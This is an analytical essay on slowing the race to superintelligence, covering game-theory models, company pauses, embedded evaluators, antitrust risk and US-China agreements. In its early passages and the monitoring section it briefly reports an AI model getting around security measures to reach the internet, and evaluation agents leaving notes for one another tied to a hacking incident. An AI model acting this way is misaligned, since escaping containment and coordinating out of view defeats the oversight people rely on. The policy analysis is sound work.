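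The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Altman has also presented three proposals for pacing the industry to employees, but getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be hard, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

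On a hopeful reading, these steps are sacrifices that could start reciprocity, in which each company answers restraint with restraint. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. Anthropic says that no security incident prompted its delay. This makes the delay better evidence of willingness to cooperate than OpenAI's pauses, since a company whose model has just escaped has its own reasons to stop.

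Amodei expects such steps to spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This would change the payoffs without government action. In the running matrix, if a company that raced lost staff and customers worth more than 1, holding back would become its best reply to a rival that held back. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but suspects that some candidates cite safety practices because they want the job, which could mislead the other companies. He also objects that a company has to keep racing towards superintelligence to lead others in this way. He says Anthropic has sometimes, but not always, accepted short-term disadvantages to do the right thing.

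A sceptic could say that the steps are too easy or too short to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they are useful for comparing the measures.

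Lifland estimates how much time the delay adds for safety, but whether the delay is a good signal depends on how much it costs Anthropic. Launching a product six weeks late could be expensive for the company even if it postpones the danger by only three days.

There are reasons to doubt that the pause was a large sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, which would mean Anthropic lost less ground to its main rival. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors apparently did not expect the pause to be ruinous, but one morning's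 trading in a volatile share is weak evidence, and they may have liked other parts of the news.

A third commenter pointed out that an employee could expose a fake pause, and Anthropic would then lose trust it needs for any later agreement. I think the delay probably did hurt Anthropic somewhat, but too little to show that it would hold back when a rival was about to overtake it.

Anthropic's conduct in January will be more informative. According to Lotz, Amodei has said that the company will postpone pretraining further if necessary. If security or alignment still fell short and Anthropic waited while a rival released a stronger model, the delay would be hard to explain as a convenient gap between projects. Starting on schedule without showing that it had met its own standard would support the sceptical reading. The 14-day wait will be tested in the same way when keeping to it means losing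 first place.

Reciprocity also predicts that OpenAI or Google would adopt a waiting period and that Anthropic would respond by lengthening its own. If each company slows down only after its own accidents, or only when its computers are busy with other work, there is no reciprocity to build on, even if their chief executives often agree in public.

The companies could also offer to sign an assurance contract with a large penalty for cheating. A developer that intends to hold back whenever its rivals do would lose little by signing, as long as the contract defined cheating clearly and inspectors rarely made mistakes. Signing would be evidence of that intention, because a developer that planned to cheat would stand to lose a lot. Refusing would be weaker evidence of a plan to cheat, because antitrust law might stop an honest company from signing too.

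## Shared institutions and monitoring among rival developers

An assurance contract between AI developers works only if they agree on what counts as cheating and have a good chance of catching it. At present, each company decides what would break its own promises and checks whether it has broken them. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and so must wait 14 days before being used to help build other models. OpenAI decides whether a rival's release allows it to relax its safeguards. A shared institution could set one standard for every developer, check whether each meets it, settle disputes and respond to breaches in ways they had all accepted beforehand.

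Disputes matter because a company can appear to have raced when it hasn't. Suppose two companies follow the trigger strategy, and in each round there is a 5% chance that one wrongly concludes the other has raced. Restraint then lasts about 20 rounds on average. If both wait for an investigator who clears up nine out of ten false alarms, it lasts about 200. But waiting also gives a company that really is racing more time before its rivals respond. At δ = 0.9 in the running matrix, restraint survives only if rivals respond within six rounds. If they need two rounds to notice a possible breach, the investigator has at most four to reach a verdict.

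### Why hidden progress helps a cheat

AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model of two firms that can race or pace along a safety threshold. Each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, L, and earn profits or cause danger only once the firm deploys them.

If one firm secretly races at speed 1 while its rival paces at speed g, and the rival takes time L to detect this, the cheat gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than the cheat, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag gives the cheat more time to grow while its rival holds back, and a bigger lead afterwards. At g = 0.5, a company that hides its progress for four months gains a lead of two months of full-speed work, which is a lot when the leading US companies are only a few months apart.

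Permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm in the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) with a hazard of 0.9. The values of cheating in the table come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula. One unit of time is how long profits take to grow about 2.7-fold in a joint race.

| Lag | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
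| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 |

Cheating becomes worthwhile once the lag exceeds about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, this limit falls to 0.09. At a hazard of 1 or more there is no limit, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that is never caught. Below 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, because the firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. Inspection therefore matters most at intermediate hazards. Even then, it makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

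### What there is to monitor

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could shorten the lag by tracking its progress before deployment. Internal models are the most direct evidence of that progress. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

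Tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the hacking incident the company disclosed in July back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that final tests could not have caught this, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself.

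An insider can fairly easily notice a large training run because it occupies many chips for weeks. But inspectors would need to do more than count runs, because a company that delays one, as Anthropic has, can continue its other research. They would need to see how the company divides its computing power between pretraining, later training, experiments and customers. Chip suppliers may know roughly how much computing power a company has, but they usually cannot see how it is used.

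The share of research done by AI is the hardest to measure, although Amodei's proposed speed limit depends on controlling it. AI may write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments, and there is no agreed way to combine the two into one figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A penalty based on AI's share of research would invite constant disputes.

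### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had hacked.

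Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have supplied access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a legal right to be there, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

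Anthropic can also require METR to remove confidential information from its reports. In the November assessment, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where Anthropic had cut something. But Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

An agreement to slow down could still work despite such redactions. A rival needs to know only whether Anthropic is keeping to the agreed pace, and an evaluator could report a breach without revealing technical details. The agreement would have to prevent the company under inspection from redacting the evaluator's conclusion about whether it complied, and rivals would have to trust an evaluator whose evidence they could not see.

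The reports would also have to come faster. METR's pilot covered the month ending 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May. A two-month wait is too long to police a 14-day rule, so evaluators would need permission to report a breach as soon as they found it.

A company that gives outside evaluators access before its rivals do helps those rivals more than itself. METR's presence at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it. Altman has promised similar access, but until every frontier developer grants it, the company that allows the most access will know the least about its competitors.

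### The government's voluntary review

US officials see some models shortly before the public does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August, as Semafor reported. Officials briefed the leading companies on the framework three days after that deadline.

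Under the framework, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears not to cover open-weight models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and it may classify the tests that determine which models count as frontier models.

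This secrecy makes the review less useful to rivals. If OpenAI doesn't know what a Google model had to pass, it learns little from hearing that the model passed. A company that volunteers may also lose up to 30 days to one that does not, which is the original dilemma on a smaller scale. And officials reportedly asked for models that are almost ready to launch, so the review may come after months of internal use.

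During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a secure environment where even the developer's employees had limited access to it. This could affect the race more. If officials enforced it, then for up to 30 days a company could not make full use of its newest model to build the next one. That would resemble Amodei's speed limit, but it would apply only to companies that volunteered.

### Who would run a shared institution

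Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have an industry forum, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety and common standards. Its members can share what they learn, but the forum cannot make any of them slow down.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model reached them would count as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary".

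Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for US brokerages. Member fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

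Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But the federal version stalled. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

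Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet said how it would enforce them.

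| Design | Who joins | Who pays | What it may order | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Developers that choose to | Members | Nothing | Members endorse only what they already do |
| Planned Standards Authority | Three founders, others undecided | Presumably members | Undecided | Founders write tests that suit their own models |
| Hassabis's body | Any developer that reaches the benchmarks | Mostly industry | Nothing at first, later a bar on US deployment | It depends on the companies for money and expertise |
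| FINRA, in finance | Brokerages, by law | Members | Rules, fines and expulsion | Members shape the rules, subject to federal approval |
| Single merged project | The companies or states that merge | Its owners | Anything its staff do | A small group controls the technology |

In the earlier example with five companies, three that hold back while the other two race do worse than if all five raced. The founders of a three-member body would therefore tend to choose standards that are easy for them to meet. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations.

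Hassabis's body could bring in companies that had not joined once the government made its tests compulsory. When three companies are holding back, a fourth gives up 1.25 by joining them, and the fifth then gives up 1. If each would lose more than 1.25 by being excluded from the US market, both would join. Compulsory membership also protects the body's independence, because a company that dislikes a verdict cannot leave and stop paying fees.

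The power that makes the body effective also gives developers a reason to capture it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, exempt models below the frontier, and eventually have the body write its own secret tests. These safeguards would help, but the staff able to write such tests would mostly come from the labs and might hope to return.

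If the rivals merged into one project, they would not need to monitor each other, because a single management would see every training run. OpenAI proposed something similar in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A merged project could still race against outsiders. It would also have no competitor with a reason to expose its mistakes, so it would need outside inspectors more than a single company does today.

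### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Antitrust law can make cooperation between companies less attractive. Suppose that agreeing to hold back exposes each company to an expected legal cost of a. In the running matrix, the payoff from mutual restraint, R, falls from 3 to 3 − a, so the fine needed to deter racing rises from 1 to 1 + a. If the companies rely on retaliation instead, the discount factor they need rises from 0.5 to (1 + a)/2, which is 0.75 when a = 0.5. When a = 1, mutual restraint is worth no more than a race, so retaliation cannot sustain it however patient the companies are.

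The main US provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could condemn a joint pause outright. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

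The table combines Felstead's distinctions between kinds of pause with the way courts usually treat technical standards.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses or publishes limits on its own | Low | Weak unless rivals respond |
| Companies agree on test methods, incident reports or auditors' qualifications | Usually low if the process is open | Makes breaches easier to recognise |
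| Companies each hire the same auditor, and one failed test pauses them all | Uncertain | Potentially strong |
| Companies agree directly to pause or to cap computing power | High | Potentially strong |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Low | Strong if enforced |

Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification, penalties for cheating and other features that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer the arrangements that do the least to end a race.

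Competitors in most industries set standards together, and AI developers can compare safety tests or agree on how to report incidents without deciding how fast anyone builds. Standard-setting creates antitrust risk when competitors use it to fix release dates or shut out a rival, for example by writing a test that open-weight models cannot pass regardless of how dangerous they are. A 2004 US law limits the antitrust damages that standards bodies face if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures, but it does not protect the participating companies.

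On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Executives can express the same opinion without agreeing to do anything, so the public statements alone seem like weak evidence. The plaintiffs may also ask about private conversations. The three largest labs had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. A court may have to examine those talks to find out what the companies agreed, even though discussing testing is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

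Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Felstead notes that a company considering a pause has to weigh years of litigation, the risk of triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement decisions.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of work. A company can admit evaluators, delay its own training run or publish its test results without an agreement with a rival, but joint limits on the pace of development may need the government's help.

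Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption broad enough to protect a pause could also protect companies that used safety talks to coordinate on prices or keep out newcomers. Guidance is easier to withdraw, and federal agencies could use it to specify which arrangements they would judge on their merits instead of condemning outright. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not have prevented the September suit, because private plaintiffs can sue over conduct that federal agencies have decided to tolerate.

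## Races between states, where no authority stands above the players

A US law could let American companies slow down together without fear of an antitrust suit, but it could not slow a company in China, because each government can bind only the developers on its own territory. No higher authority can bind the governments themselves. No court can fine the United States or China for building AI too fast, and either could leave a treaty whenever it chose. An agreement between them would have no outside enforcer, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

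### How treaties enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett studies environmental treaties between states that have no authority above them to enforce the terms. In a 1994 model, he found that a treaty sustained only by its shared benefits attracts many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it. When cooperation would bring large gains, each country also has a strong incentive to leave the work to others.

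A better-designed treaty changes what countries gain by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give two examples: the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, and the technical standards for oil tankers in MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Earlier rules had limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. The new standards required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which port inspectors could see. As more countries adopted the rule, a tanker without these tanks could enter fewer ports.

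Inspectors can check equipment more easily than conduct, so an AI treaty could copy the tanker rule and require data centres to install equipment that records how they use their chips. States would feel less pressure to join, though, because a data centre never has to enter a foreign port as a tanker does. Trade restrictions also threaten the United States and China less than they threaten smaller countries.

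### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared catastrophe can also make restraint self-enforcing, if everyone knows how much restraint is enough to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students, who played once in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

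If the other nine each gave 15 chips, the tenth student could avoid the €15 loss by spending €6. Mutual cooperation was therefore an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. In another version of the game, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and each extra €1 chip within that range lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Including the usual €0.05 return, the chip was worth €0.20 to the student who gave it and €2 to the group, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

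When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and the average group gave just over 150 chips. It made no significant difference whether they also knew the exact size of the loss. When they did not know the threshold, the average group gave fewer than 80 chips and none of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The students still pledged about as much, but roughly four in five gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

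Partial knowledge of the threshold for catastrophe helps surprisingly little. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range of possible thresholds in a second experiment. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and four of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

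Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning partway through the game could rescue a group. Groups of six contributed over ten rounds towards a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Without a warning, 30% of groups gave at least $120, the average threshold. This rose to 70% among groups that learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, had almost no effect.

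Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, and tests are unlikely to locate that level to within 10%. Governments can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still fail to cooperate, because each can hope that its own next step is safe. A treaty that sets its own limit and penalizes crossing it can work without anyone knowing where control would actually be lost.

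### A race that a breakthrough can end

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two equal countries. Each either develops AI at a careful pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risk. One of them eventually builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

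Let V be the difference in value between getting there first and second. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country's chance against a racing one is x, which is less than 50%. If either country races, both also bear an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or war. Racing against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)V

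and costs it c. If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it is a stag hunt, and these payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if it is at least g/c confident that its rival will too. For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 25%. Then g is 20. A cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 gives a stag hunt in which each country needs 67% confidence.

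Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability p it does not arrive in a given round, and the countries collect T, R, P or S from ordinary progress in AI. If both race forever after any defection, restraint lasts when

c + p(R − P)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + p(T − P).

The left side is the safety and later rounds of cooperation that a country loses by breaking the pact. The right side is its immediate gain, which is a better chance at the prize and a higher payoff that round if no breakthrough comes. The table applies the condition to the example above, using the running matrix (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2) for the payoffs from ordinary progress.

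| Cost of a reckless race, c | Chance of a breakthrough per round below which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 74% |

In all four rows, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if played only once. When it is repeated, restraint is possible if the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. If the countries fear a reckless race, restraint can hold even when they expect the breakthrough sooner. Without retaliation, restraint would fail in every row. A country can retaliate only if it notices the other accelerating, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

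The model assumes that a breakthrough is equally likely in each round whatever the countries do, so holding back makes AGI safer but doesn't delay it. It also assumes that the two countries agree about the risks and are equally capable. The United States and China differ in both respects, and a country that thought c was small could keep both in the race.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

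*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that it could be in countries' own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, which each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both countries lose C. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, and in the main example a racer has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses.

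The table gives the outcomes their formulas imply at W = 1 for different values of C. When C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
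| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

A country far ahead gains little by racing, so it may pause even if its rival does not. The rival may see that pause as its only chance to catch up. If the two are evenly matched, moderate fear of catastrophe produces a stag hunt, and extreme fear makes both pause without any agreement.

Abraham and colleagues' model never produces that last result. Once one country races, both bear the cost c whoever wins, so holding back alone only lowers a country's chance of being first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger comes only from a reckless winner. A country that pauses against an equally matched rival still wins 18% of the time, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. Pausing alone therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%, which is worth the lower chance of winning if C is above 8.9.

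In the equations, however, "pausing" means careful development that still ends with a winner, so a pausing country can win 18% of the time. A country that had stopped work on superintelligence could hardly do that, and under a real moratorium nobody would build it. If each country valued that outcome at 0, the same as losing safely at W = 1, a joint moratorium would be an equilibrium only when C exceeded 5.7. Mutual racing would remain an equilibrium at any C, because a country that stopped alone would leave victory to its rival without reducing the risk at all. With this change, self-interest in both models could sustain a moratorium but could not start one without some assurance about the other side.

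Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that began that year. Most of this evidence concerns scientists and the American public, and Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. There is little evidence here of what Chinese leaders believe, and the model depends on each country's own estimate of the cost, C.

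### How AI compares with weapons that states have limited

States have restrained dangerous technologies before without an authority above them. Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions. The ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
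| Overlap of military and economic motives | Small, despite a large civilian industry | Small, despite civilian nuclear power | Almost complete |
| Separating civilian from military use | Difficult | Difficult, but enrichment is partly visible | Inseparable |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Inspectors can track materials | Software is hard to observe, large computing sites less so |
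| Harm to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, because leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time to agree | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan concludes that AI is a harder case on most dimensions. The count overstates the difference somewhat, because the first three rows all partly reflect one fact, that the same AI is useful to both armies and businesses. That fact is still a serious obstacle, because a country that slowed AI could lose a large part of its economic growth, whereas countries that gave up chemical weapons lost little income.

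High barriers to frontier AI development help arms control by limiting the number of countries that have to agree. The most speculative comparison between AI and earlier weapons concerns timing. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and a comprehensive treaty followed in 1993. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, and states agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In both cases, governments learned from seeing the weapons used. With AI, they might have to agree before the worst has happened, and nobody knows how long they have.

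### What each lever rewards

*Verification of computing use* makes restraint less risky and, in a repeated game, makes retaliation possible, but it doesn't by itself reward restraint. Dasdan notes that better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware a given capability needs. Electricity use is only an indirect sign of AI development, because cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining also use a lot of it. Verification can also start a contest between states hiding their work and states spying on it, particularly if inspectors could take technical secrets home.

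*Shared benefits* reduce the reward for racing. In the earlier example, where coming first was worth 100 and coming second 20, suppose the winner must give 20 to the loser. The difference between first and second place falls from 80 to 40, and g falls from 20 to 10. Any catastrophe cost above 10, instead of 20, then turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 likewise halves the cost at which two equals can sustain a joint pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. However, a country with a decisive lead could keep everything, and nobody could force it to share. Sharing discoveries or computing power during the race would be more credible than promising a share of the prize afterwards.

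*Export controls* on advanced chips slow a rival whether or not it holds back, so they give it no reason to hold back. If they widen the leader's advantage, they can also make a joint pause harder to sustain. In the moratorium model, raising the leader's chance of victory from 50% to 73% increases the harm from a catastrophe needed to sustain the pause from 1.6 to 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain by cutting corners. Export controls also encourage a rival to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count. The United States could reward restraint by offering to relax the controls in return for inspections. However, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two countries' September 2026 talks on AI incidents left out chip controls.

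An *international agency* could inspect data centres and give both sides the same evidence about a suspected breach, but it could not force a great power to admit its inspectors. Membership would reward restraint only if it brought something valuable, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering members help with civilian nuclear power. Some proposals would go further and move all the most advanced AI development into a single global project, but governments would probably compete over who controlled it.

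*Deterrence by sabotage* is the most dangerous of these levers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. If country A races while B holds back, B gets 0 in the running matrix. If sabotage stops A in time, both get 3, but B also loses d to retaliation. B has reason to carry out the threat only if d is less than 3, and A is deterred only if it believes this. The threat encourages restraint if B attacks only after a breach. But a country that feared falling behind might attack a rival that had kept its word, so each would have reason to hide its data centres and build up its cyberweapons.

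### Rivals who want to stay ahead

Some critics think that no design can succeed because the United States and China each want to dominate the other. This objection has force, since a country that cares about its relative position will not be content with an agreement that benefits both if the other gains more. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed to Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

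This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't rule out a joint agreement. Suppose each country subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. In the running matrix, mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 to each country and a joint race 1, so both still gain from restraint. The temptation to cheat is larger, and the discount factor needed for the trigger strategy rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Agreement becomes impossible only if a country minds its rival's gains as much as it values its own. Such a country would also be indifferent to a disaster that hurt both equally, which seems unlikely of either government.

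Hostile states have reached agreements before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Critics can point out that the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. But that treaty had no system of verification, so the Soviet violation is better evidence against trusting unchecked promises than against agreements between rivals.

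The two countries may also have different priorities. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may concentrate on spreading their use. If so, China would give up less by accepting a limit on frontier training, and the United States might ask for something else in return. Any agreement would also have to last beyond the term of the American president who signed it.

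### A hotline and a proposed compact

The first steps between the two governments are small. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, hold regular talks about the technology's risks and benefits, and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

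The channel does not limit what either country builds. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a warning about a serious accident could convince the other side that racing is more dangerous than it had thought. But a government might prefer to stay silent, since a warning would reveal that it has lost control of something. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

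Before a further summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would make a later agreement easier, because each side would know what the other meant by a dangerous model. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatened humanity. Xi's statement does not commit China to any particular pace, so it gives the United States little assurance that China would slow down too.

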